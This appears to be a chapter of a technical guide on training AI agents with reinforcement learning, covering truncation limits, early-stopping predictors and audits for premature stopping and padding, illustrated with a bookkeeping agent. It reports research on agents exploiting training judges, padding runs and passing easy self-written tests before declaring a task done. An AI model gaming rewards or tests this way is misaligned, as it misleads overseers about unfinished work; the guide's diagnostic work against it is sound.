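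The table gives the result for four common choices. For partial credit, it assumes that half of the truncated runs already have a correct ledger and earn 0.45 for it, and that the rest earn 0.

| Treatment of a truncated run | Break-even chance of finishing in time | Behaviour it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.33 | Continuing when the chance is reasonable |
| Fixed penalty of −0.5 | 0.57 | Stopping early unless success is likely |
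| Partial credit for correct work | 0.11 | Doing the work even if there may be no time to close it |
| Exclusion from training | 0 | Continuing however small the chance |

Scoring truncated runs as **zero** is the simplest choice, but it hides differences between them. An agent that was one step from finishing scores the same as one that was repeating the same actions. If every attempt at a task reaches the limit, all the scores are equal and the agent learns nothing from that task.

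**A fixed penalty** gives the agent a stronger reason to finish in time. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to use tools safely and scores complete runs against a list of criteria. It gives −0.5 to runs that don't reach the stop condition, on the grounds that incomplete runs can't be scored reliably. Complete runs score between −1 and 1 before a separate penalty for missing reasoning. A complete run that meets less than a quarter of its criteria by weight therefore scores below −0.5, so an agent likely to do that badly would score higher by running out of tokens.

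One of their comparison methods gives incomplete runs zero instead, but it also scores complete runs differently, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the penalty. In the bookkeeping example, a truncated run may leave the ledger in the same state as an early stop, without the false claim that the account is reconciled. The accountant would probably prefer the truncated run, but with the penalty its reward is 0.8 lower than the early stop's.

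*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, uses a milder version. It penalizes only unsuccessful runs for reaching the cap, and the final reward for a valid run can't fall below zero, so the most a valid run can lose is its partial credit.

**Partial credit** requires a check that works on unfinished runs. FrogNano's hidden tests can score the code as the agent left it, so Kim and colleagues give 0.5 to a run that solves the task but reaches a limit on context, turns or time. The agent is therefore rewarded for solving the task, and rewarded more if it also finishes within the limits. After training, it reached the turn limit in 9.8% of runs in software it had not trained with, compared with 31.6% for the original model. The training also included a length penalty, so partial credit may not explain the improvement.

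If a judge awarded the partial credit instead, it could reward work that only looked promising. Suppose the judge gave 0.45 to any tidy run that was cut off. An early stop earns 0.3, so the bookkeeping agent could score higher by repeating checks until it reached the limit.

**Exclusion** removes truncated runs from the update. The remaining runs either stopped early and scored 0.3 or were completed and scored 0.9, so training makes continuing more likely even if the agent rarely finishes in time. This may be useful when the limit is only there for convenience during training, but it's a poor choice when the agent has to stay within a real budget.

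Exclusion also removes the late steps of long runs. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer from screenshots, argues that these steps often decide success or failure, so dropping them biases the agent towards behaviour from early in a run. Its runs can reach about 200,000 tokens, but the model can process only 144,000. The training code therefore divides each long run into slices and gives every slice the reward for the whole run.

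A developer can also let training runs go past the budget and reduce their scores afterwards. Lamb and colleagues did this in most of the rewards they compared, because the agent can still learn how to solve the task from a run that overspends. This helps most when successes within the budget are rare. Of these rewards, the one that came closest on average to the best method at each budget combined two penalties of at most 0.5 each. One grew with how often the agent exceeded a particular budget, and the other with how far the current run exceeded it. Learning the first penalty separately for each budget keeps the agent from making up for overspending on tight budgets by staying within generous ones.

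### How a limit changes the training data

A limit can bias a reward model even if the developer scores truncated runs carefully during reinforcement learning. Suppose the company collects 100 runs from a month with many combined payments. Given enough steps, 40 would succeed, but only 10 of those would finish within the 15-step limit. If the company labels every truncated run a failure, the success rate in the data falls from 40% to 10%, and no successful run has more than 15 steps.

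A reward model trained on this data could learn that long runs fail. If the company later raises the limit to 30 steps, the model may give low scores to correct runs of 20 or 25. An agent trained on those scores would learn to stop sooner, so the next round of data would contain even fewer successful long runs. Easy months would be much less affected, because most of their successful runs finish well within the limit.

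The company should therefore label a truncated run "unknown" unless a trusted check establishes what the ledger contained. It should also collect some runs of hard months under a higher limit, because treating unknown runs as missing data avoids false labels but doesn't supply the successful long runs needed to train the reward model.

This matters particularly when training and use have different limits. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) allows coding agents 60 turns in training and 150 in evaluation. With the shorter limit, it takes less compute to collect several attempts at each task, and the longer one gives the trained agent more turns to read, check and submit its work. Tests determine the reward, so the difference can't mislead a reward model. But a reward model trained on those training runs would have no examples from turns 61 to 150.

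The same system counts a submission on the last permitted turn as complete, and counts a run that exceeds both the turn and context limits as one truncation. A patch that the agent has prepared but not submitted does not count as a submission. A developer who copies this design should therefore record whether the work was correct when the run reached its limit, because an agent with a correct but unsubmitted patch has a different problem from one that never found the bug.

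### Stopping runs that are likely to fail

A fixed limit stops every run at the same point. Some newer systems try to save more by predicting which runs will fail.

*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) monitors coding agents with a separate language model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained on earlier runs with known outcomes. The model reads the three most recent steps at step 5 and every third step afterwards, and ends the run if the estimated chance of failure is above a threshold.

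*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's internal activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text, to predict whether a run will fail. A simple classifier called a probe makes this prediction after each of the first six rounds. The developer chooses what share of successful runs must survive all six checks, and the software searches for thresholds that meet this target while saving as many tokens as possible.

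*ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) stops runs early while training a model on mathematics problems. At each token, it measures how much less probable the chosen token was than the most probable one. It stops the run when a running average of these gaps is large compared with the value function's estimate of the reward still to come.

*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes Contextual Early Reward, a method that stops every training run still going at turn 40. A judge then scores the unfinished work against criteria for that task, which a stronger model wrote in advance by comparing successful and failed runs.

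| System | Where it stops runs | Saving | Loss of runs that would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| StopLoss, SWE-bench Verified | Deployment | 4.5% of the cost per solved task | 1.0% of successes |
| StopLoss, SWE-bench Pro | Deployment | 24.2% of the cost per solved task | 27.8% of successes |
| Probe cascade, 90% target | Deployment | 25–60% of tokens | About 10% of successes |
| Probe cascade, 95% target | Deployment | 14–45% of tokens | About 5% of successes |
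| ESPO, 7-billion-parameter model | Training | 22% of tokens | 2.7% in a test on a smaller model |
| Contextual Early Reward | Training | 52.7% of tokens | Not measured, since all runs stop by turn 40 |

The StopLoss rows, which are for GPT-5.6 Luna, show why cost per solved task can be misleading. On SWE-bench Pro, total spending fell by about 45%, but the number of solved tasks fell by 28%. That is a good trade for someone who can attempt more tasks, but a company that needs every month reconciled would have to repeat the lost work.

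Liang and colleagues set the threshold to stop at most 5% of successful runs in their calibration data. They suggest that the loss was larger on SWE-bench Pro partly because successful runs there were longer, with a median of 16 steps instead of 13, and so went through more checks. This is a form of termination bias. If each check wrongly stopped 2% of successful runs, independently of the others, an eight-step bookkeeping run would go through two checks and have a 4% risk of being wrongly stopped, while a 20-step run would go through six checks and have an 11% risk. The first check would come right after step 5, before the agent could trace the payment.

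Ruan and colleagues avoid part of this problem by setting a target for the whole run instead of for each check. The share of successful runs that the system let finish was within 2.4 percentage points of the target in all 24 combinations of task, model and target. But showing with 95% confidence that at least 99% of successful runs will survive requires at least 299 successful runs that were not used to choose the thresholds, even if the system wrongly stops none of them. The method also needs access to the agent's activations, which a company using a model through an outside provider usually lacks. In one case, savings fell from about 42% to 10% when the method used only features such as token probabilities and error messages.

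A more accurate predictor isn't always worth its price. On runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5 predicted failures better than StopLoss, but its checks cost 45% as much as the runs themselves and avoided only 16% of their cost. In Liang and colleagues' analysis, stopping lowers the cost per solved task only if

share of execution cost avoided > monitoring cost as a share of execution cost + share of successes lost

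### When the predictor's errors enter training

At deployment, a wrong prediction loses one run and leaves the agent unchanged. In training, the same error changes what the agent learns.

Suppose success at the bookkeeping task scores 0.9, failure scores 0 and an early stop scores 0.3. With a 40% chance of success, continuing has an expected score of 0.36, so the agent should continue. If a predictor misclassifies half of the successful searches as aimless, stops them and scores them 0, the expected score falls to 0.18 and the agent learns to stop after step 5. Because the agent then attempts step 6 less often, the developer also has fewer successful searches for correcting the predictor.

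ESPO gives every run it stops a score of −1, so a mistaken stop carries a larger penalty. Pardo and colleagues would bootstrap after a stop that the task did not cause, whereas ESPO treats a predicted failure as a real one. The results suggest that this can work when the predictions are good. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 46.3% with ESPO and 45.3% with ordinary training. When Li and colleagues stopped the same share of runs at random, accuracy fell to 42.4%.

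To measure how often ESPO stops a run that would have been correct, Li and colleagues let runs continue past the point where ESPO would have ended them, and excluded the later tokens from training. They report a rate of 2.7%, but describe it both as a share of all runs and as a share of correct ones. If it is a share of all runs, and ESPO stops a quarter of runs as intended, about one in nine stopped runs would have been correct. They have not tested the method on agents that use tools, and they note that it can miss errors the model makes confidently.

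Contextual Early Reward has a judge score stopped runs instead of automatically counting them as failures, so the judge's errors enter training. When one run eventually passed the tests and another failed, the judge ranked the passing run higher in only 60.9% of pairs. Some disagreement between its rankings and the test results is unavoidable, because the outcome can depend on what happens after turn 40. Even so, the trained agents solved 51.6% of test problems, compared with 49.7% for agents trained on complete runs and final tests. Random errors may partly cancel out over many runs.

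An error that always affects the same step won't cancel out. If the bookkeeping agent's runs were cut off after step 5, the reward would never cover an attempt to trace the payment. The agent could learn to prepare well but would get no practice at the hard step. Before using any early stop in training, the developer should let a random sample of the stopped runs continue, apply the trusted check to them, and report results separately for hard tasks and long runs.

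### Choosing and testing a limit

1. **Collect runs with a generous limit.** The sample should include each type of task and several attempts at the hard ones. Record steps, tokens and time, because any of them may become the limit.
2. **Keep the runs that pass the trusted check.** Failed runs that loop until the limit say little about how much time a successful run needs.
3. **Look at lengths separately for each type of task.** Suppose 95 of 100 successful runs come from easy months and take at most 12 steps, while the other five come from hard months and take 18 to 26. A limit that covers 95% of all successes could be 12 steps, which would cut off every success in a hard month. The company could instead set the limit at 30, or use different limits for the two kinds of month.
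4. **Raise the limit on a sample of truncated runs.** If the agent doesn't know its budget, the software can let these runs continue from where they stopped. If it does, the developer should repeat the tasks from the beginning with the higher budget stated, because the agent may plan differently.
5. **Compare the extra successes with the extra cost.** Suppose the company continues 100 truncated runs for an average of 12 more steps, and 20 of them pass the accountant's check. Each extra success has cost 60 steps, which may be much cheaper than having an accountant do the work. If none of 60 continued runs passes, the true share could still be as high as 5%.

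The developer should also read some of the runs that reach the higher limit, because a lack of time may not be the problem. Kim and colleagues' original model reached the turn limit in about 96% of runs under one set of agent software, often without using the required submission action. When they switched to simpler software, in which a message without a tool request ends the run, the share of problems solved rose from 8.3% to 37.2% with the other run settings unchanged.

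Training changes how long successful runs take, so the developer should repeat the test on later versions of the agent. If successful runs start to cluster just below the limit, the limit may be cutting off other runs that would succeed with only a few more steps.

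## Finding premature stopping and padding in a trained agent

A reward can rank finished runs well and still damage an agent in training, as R-AIRL's dense reward did. The developer therefore has to keep measuring the agent while it trains. If the agent stops too early or pads more often, further tests can show whether the cause is the reward, the agent's ability, or its judgement of when the task is done.

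### What to record during training

At regular intervals, the developer runs the agent on a fixed set of tasks kept out of training and records:

- the average learned reward
- the success rate on the trusted check
- the distribution of stopping steps for each type of task, with truncated runs counted separately
- the share of the agent's own endings that leave required work undone
- the share of steps that the developer could remove without changing the result

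The developer should look for trends in the raw learned reward, because the average is always zero after GRPO subtracts its baseline. If a discriminator trains alongside the agent, the scale of its scores can also change, so the developer should score old and new runs with the same saved copy of the discriminator.

Stopping steps need to be recorded separately for each type of task because padding in one type can offset early stopping in another when they are averaged together. Suppose padding lengthens runs in easy months from 8 steps to 11, while early stopping shortens runs in hard months from 14 to 11. With equal numbers of each, the overall average stays at 11.

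The rule for penalising redundant steps is also a safer way to count removable ones. It counts a repeated check only if the ledger hasn't changed since the last one. Another method is to delete a step, replay the agent's other recorded actions, and compare the final ledgers. This would wrongly classify tracing the stray payment as removable, because the recorded correction in step 7 already contains what the agent learned in step 6.

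The table gives invented measurements for two bookkeeping agents that share their first 100 updates and then train on different learned rewards.

| Checkpoint | Learned reward | Trusted success | Median stopping step | Endings with work left | Removable steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.55 | 30% | 8 | 60% | 12% |
| Update 100 | 0.64 | 38% | 8 | 52% | 10% |
| Update 200, agent A | 0.72 | 22% | 5 | 74% | 3% |
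| Update 200, agent B | 0.72 | 22% | 15 | 74% | 60% |

Reward and trusted success rise together up to update 100. After that, the reward keeps rising while success falls, which is the main warning sign that the agent is learning to exploit an error in the reward. If success stays flat while the reward rises, the sign is weaker, because the agent may be doing better partial work that a pass-or-fail check doesn't measure. The last three columns show that agent A has learned to stop early and agent B has learned to pad its runs, although their rewards and success rates are identical.

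The trusted check needs enough runs to distinguish a real fall in the success rate from chance. With 100 reviewed runs, a measured success rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Using the same tasks at every checkpoint makes comparisons more precise. When the warning sign appears, the developer should pause training and return to the last good checkpoint (update 100 in the example).

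### Evaluating with a different judge

A second judge can give an earlier warning when the trusted check is impractical to run often. In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to answer questions about whole books by searching a few passages at a time and saving notes. During training, a judge built on Qwen3-14B compared the agent's answers with known ones. They reported results from a much larger judge, Qwen3-235B, so that tricks that work only on the training judge would not inflate the agent's accuracy.

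The agent frequently exploited the training judge in early experiments, so the researchers added a screen for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length. An answer that fails the screen loses all its reward, including any credit for good notes. They also traced one anomalous validation score to reward hacking and tightened the limit on answer length in response.

A second judge doesn't replace the trusted check, because the two judges may share some errors. Both of these judges belong to the Qwen family and use the same grading prompt. They also had known answers, which a judge of bookkeeping runs would usually lack. If both judges accepted a confident summary as proof of completion, their scores would rise together while the ledger stayed unfinished. The accountant's time is best spent on runs where the judges disagree, plus a random sample of those where they agree.

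The same experiments show why a developer should record behaviour as well as accuracy. Before reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues trained one copy of the agent on examples of good note-taking and gave another none. Both began reinforcement learning with about the same validation accuracy, but within 20 updates the copy without examples had almost completely stopped carrying its notes into a fresh context. It finished about 15% behind the other. The researchers think it had rarely produced useful notes, so training had nothing to reinforce and taught it to avoid the tool. A bookkeeping agent that rarely succeeds at step 6 could abandon that step for the same reason.

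### Making the agent continue

The most direct way to test whether an agent stopped too early is to reject its stop action and let the run continue. For example, the test could use 100 runs in which the bookkeeping agent stopped after step 5. In half of them, the software sends only an instruction to continue until the task is complete. In the other half, it adds that one payment is still unexplained. The accountant then checks the ledgers.

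| Result after a general message | Result after naming the payment | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Often succeeds | Often succeeds | The agent could find and do the work, so the reward may favour stopping |
| Rarely succeeds | Often succeeds | The agent did not recognise that work remained |
| Rarely succeeds | Rarely succeeds | The agent cannot do the next step |

Even the general message implies that something is missing, so an agent that wrongly believed it had finished might look again and find the payment. To check for this, the developer can copy the conversation at the point where the agent stopped and ask the agent in the copy whether any required work remains. If it names the payment, it had the information to continue.

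The success rate after continuing also shows whether stopping was a mistake. Suppose 40% of the continued runs succeed. That rate is between the accountant's break-even chance of 11% and the learned reward's 57%, so the reward is discouraging an attempt she would want. If 5% succeed, stopping is reasonable and the agent should report the unexplained payment.

Some finished runs should go through the same test, because an agent told to continue might spoil a correct ledger or repeat checks. A developer who plans to use forced continuation as a permanent fix needs to know how often that happens.

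### Scoring a run at every possible ending

Forced continuation tests the agent, but the developer can also test what the reward encourages by taking the agent's own runs, having the agent write a closing message after each step, and scoring every resulting ending with the reward. The agent's closing messages are more like the ones the reward will score in training than messages written by the developer would be.

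| Where the run ends | Learned reward | Accountant's score |
|---|---|---|
| After step 3 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| After step 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| After a failed attempt at step 6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| After a successful step 6 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| After step 7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| After step 8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The test has to include failed runs as well as successful ones. With this invented reward, the incentive to stop comes from the failed runs, which make up 60% of the agent's runs and lose 0.4 each. A developer who truncated only successful runs would find little wrong, because in those runs the score dips slightly at step 6 and then climbs well above its value at step 5.

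For padding, the same test shows whether the score keeps rising as the agent repeats its checks. If the score stays level but the agent still pads, the cause may lie in the training algorithm, the step penalty, the limit, or an earlier version of the reward. For example, a discriminator may have scored long runs higher at update 50 and stopped doing so by update 200, after the agent had already learned to pad.

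### Retraining with the trusted check

The tests so far show what the reward encourages and what the agent can do. To find out whether the reward caused the behaviour, the developer has to change the reward and train again.

The company could choose 40 months that its accountants have already reconciled, so that a program can compare the agent's ledger with theirs and an accountant only has to review the differences. With eight attempts at each month, one pass produces 320 runs. The developer trains two copies of the agent from the same checkpoint, one on the learned reward and the other on the trusted check, and keeps the tasks, limit, penalty and algorithm the same. Both copies then work on months that were not in their training.

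If only the copy trained on the learned reward stops early, the learned reward is very likely the cause. If both copies stop early, the cause is more likely limited ability or something else they share, such as the step penalty. Repeating the comparison two or three times helps separate a real difference from the randomness of training.

Both copies should start from a checkpoint before the problem appeared. An agent that has almost stopped attempting step 6 may keep avoiding it even under a perfect reward, because it produces no successful attempts for training to reinforce. Someone comparing the two copies would then wrongly conclude that the learned reward did not cause the problem.

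### Early exits and timeouts on long tasks

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents end long command-line tasks. The study tested 15 models on 46 tasks, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing a broken data pipeline. Each run can last up to 90 minutes. A program then scores each part of the task from 0 to 1, mostly using hidden tests, and a run passes if its overall score is at least 0.95.

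Only 30 of the 690 runs passed. Li and colleagues attribute 518 of the 660 failures (79%) to timeouts and 124 (19%) to early exits, in which the agent stopped by itself. Software errors account for the rest. Timeouts were the main cause of failure for every model.

The timed-out runs were mostly far from complete, with each model's average score between 0.10 and 0.35. Li and colleagues count 14 early exits with a score of 0.75 or more, which they call false finishes. In these runs the agent had done most of the work and stopped with plenty of time left. Half of them come from one task, where seven different models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87. Because so many models missed the same remaining work, the task itself probably makes that work hard to notice.

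Kimi K2.6's early exits came much sooner, with an average score of 0.11, compared with 0.51 for the later Kimi K2.7 Code. A low score could mean that the agent gave up, or that it misunderstood the task and believed it had finished.

The benchmark measures behaviour but does not show that a learned reward caused it. It doesn't compare versions of a model trained with different rewards or make agents continue after an early exit. Its partial scores are useful for choosing runs to test further. A developer could resume the 14 false finishes with a message naming the failed requirement, and resume the low-scoring exits with a verified route instead.

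### Continuing after useless results

An agent can also prolong a run after recognising that it is making no progress. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents eight actions to answer each question with a search tool that sometimes failed. A failed search returned an unrelated paragraph instead of an error message. After each result, the researchers asked the agent in a separate copy of the conversation whether the result was useful or useless, so the question could not affect the run.

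When the tool failed throughout, every model whose judgements were recorded called 97–100% of the results useless. Yet after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one without being forced to. When the software forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

To find out what the agents' stopping depended on, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions at the same step:

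contrast = chance of answering when every result so far was useless − chance of answering when the latest result was useless but an earlier one was useful

A positive value means a longer run of useless results makes stopping more likely. An agent that decides when to stop based only on how long it has been running scores zero, and one that stops because it found something useful earlier scores below zero. The four open-weight models scored between −0.11 and −0.02, so longer runs of useless results did not make them more likely to stop.

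Stating the budget made the smaller models answer more often, but mostly on the last permitted action. When the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions, these models waited until the sixteenth to answer. They ran about twice as many searches but succeeded no more often. A developer can easily run the same test, and if a larger budget makes runs longer but no more successful, the agent is probably timing its answer to the action limit.

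A rule in the surrounding software worked more consistently. After five consecutive useless judgements, it left answering as the only available action. The rule raised average success by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open-weight models and Claude Haiku 4.5. The threshold needs tuning, because an agent could no longer use a tool that recovers on the sixth attempt.

With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of questions when the tool kept failing, compared with 11% without it. But reasoning also made the model stop too early. When the tool recovered after two failures, it answered 47% of questions before receiving any real result.

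These experiments don't trace the habit to a learned reward. Search-R1, an agent trained to search with reinforcement learning, still used its entire budget on 45% of questions when its tool was failing, so training on outcomes doesn't necessarily teach an agent when to give up. A model could also sometimes answer these questions from memory, but no model can recall what an unexplained payment was for. The equivalent rule for the bookkeeping agent should therefore make it report the payment as unexplained rather than guess.

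### Stopping after an easy self-made test

In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Yuqian Fu describes a pattern from training and evaluating coding agents. The agent reasons about which tests an evaluator will probably run, writes a few easy ones itself, and declares the task done as soon as they pass. In an example Fu takes from Google DeepMind's research on the training method MONA, the agent tests only that a function returns an empty list when given an empty list, then writes a function that always returns an empty list.

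Fu attributes this behaviour to the agent guessing how a grader will score it and doing just enough to pass. Fu is reporting a practitioner's observation, without counts or a controlled comparison, and acknowledges that the underlying cause is still unclear. An agent could also behave this way because it believes its own tests prove that the code works.

In support, Fu quotes a description of "agentic laziness" from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, which uses the term for models that stop prematurely, give incomplete answers or cut corners. The card discusses this behaviour in connection with the limit on how much text a model can process, and doesn't attribute it to a guessed grader. Anthropic trained the model with precise information about how much of that space it had used, so that it would learn to wrap up near the limit and persist when the limit was far away.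 Anthropic found this effective in combination with other measures, but gives no figures for the problem or the improvement. The card therefore confirms that Anthropic saw the behaviour, but it supports a different remedy from the one Fu's explanation would suggest.

A developer can test Fu's explanation by varying what they tell the agent about grading. They could tell it in half the runs that hidden tests cover unusual inputs, and in the other half give it the same requirements without mentioning tests. If the agent works longer and solves more only when it expects hidden tests, its stopping depends on expected grading. Fu reports that forcing the agent to keep working, or fine-tuning it on better examples, helps considerably in practice, but the success of either fix wouldn't show why the agent stopped early.

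### Auditing again after every repair

Removing one bias can lead training to exploit another, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on a learned reward minus a per-token length penalty, with four training runs at each of three penalty strengths (including zero).

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
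|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of confidence to separate right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have approved the repair.

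Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the harm. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the harm to shortening answers, which discourages expressions of doubt, and to reward models favouring confidence. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out the facts, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

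They also retested two published methods for removing length bias on five reward models, using each model to choose the best of several answers. On AlpacaEval's open-ended instructions, one method reduced the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now scored shorter answers higher, and for three of them this bias was stronger than the original correlation. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, all five scored longer answers higher, and accuracy fell by 3.6 points with one of them. Training compares attempts at the same task, so the near-zero overall correlation was falsely reassuring.

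A mathematical result in the paper shows that no score on a fixed set of examples can guarantee a successful repair, even if the developer knows the true quality of every example. In a simplified case, the learned reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, all normally distributed and on the same scale. If the developer removes length from the sum, the average true quality after training changes by

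−ρ / β

Here ρ is the correlation between length and quality in the starting model's own outputs, and β controls how closely training keeps the model to its original behaviour. With β = 2 and the same reward and fixed examples, quality falls by 0.25 if ρ is 0.5 and rises by 0.25 if ρ is −0.5. Removing credit for length could therefore make a bookkeeping agent worse if its longer runs are usually the complete ones, or better if they are mostly padded.

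Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting the problem elsewhere. They recommend testing a repaired reward on at least two different starting models, either in a short training run or by using it to select among each model's answers. The developer should measure true success and several features the repair did not target, including confidence and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). Their experiments use single responses, so developers of agents should also measure the number of steps, message length and false claims of completion.

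When a repair lowers success, testing weaker versions helps explain why. If half the length correction improves success but the full correction reduces it, the developer has overcorrected. If no strength of correction improves success, length was probably a useful sign of whether the work was complete, and the developer needs a more direct measure of completion.

Something similar may have happened in a commercial product. Fortune (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, examined nearly 7,000 sessions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and concluded that it had become lazy, for instance by ending its reasoning early. Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. It is unclear from the report how much of the problem came from that change, but a fresh audit should look for this kind of side effect.

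### From symptom to repair

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, trusted success falls, and runs end before the hard step | The reward favours stopping | Score successful and failed runs at every ending, then retrain with the trusted check | Lower the score for unfinished work and stop penalising honest failed attempts so heavily |
| Reward and removable steps rise while trusted success does not | The reward gives credit for padding | Score complete runs and their padded copies | Reward progress instead of step count, or penalise redundant steps |
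| The agent stops early and fails even after a message naming the remaining work | It cannot do the next step | Give it a verified route | Train the missing skill and give credit for an honest report |
| The agent succeeds only after a message naming the remaining work | It does not recognise unfinished work | Compare general and specific messages | Require evidence for each part of the task before the agent can stop |
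| The agent continues after calling its results useless | Its judgement does not affect when it stops | Compare decisions at the same step and double the budget | Force an answer or honest report after a set number of useless results |
| Many runs reach the limit while still making progress | The limit is too low or the agent is too slow | Continue a sample under a higher limit | Raise the limit or train the agent to work faster |
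| Run length changes although the reward is neutral about it | The training algorithm weights tokens by run length | Train with and without division by length | Remove the division and check the new weighting |
| The training judge reports improvement but a second judge does not | The agent exploits the training judge | Apply the trusted check where the judges disagree | Correct the judge and resume from an earlier checkpoint |
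| A repair fixes one measure and worsens another | The repair removed useful information or exposed another bias | Try weaker versions and repeat every measurement | Weaken or replace the repair, then audit again |
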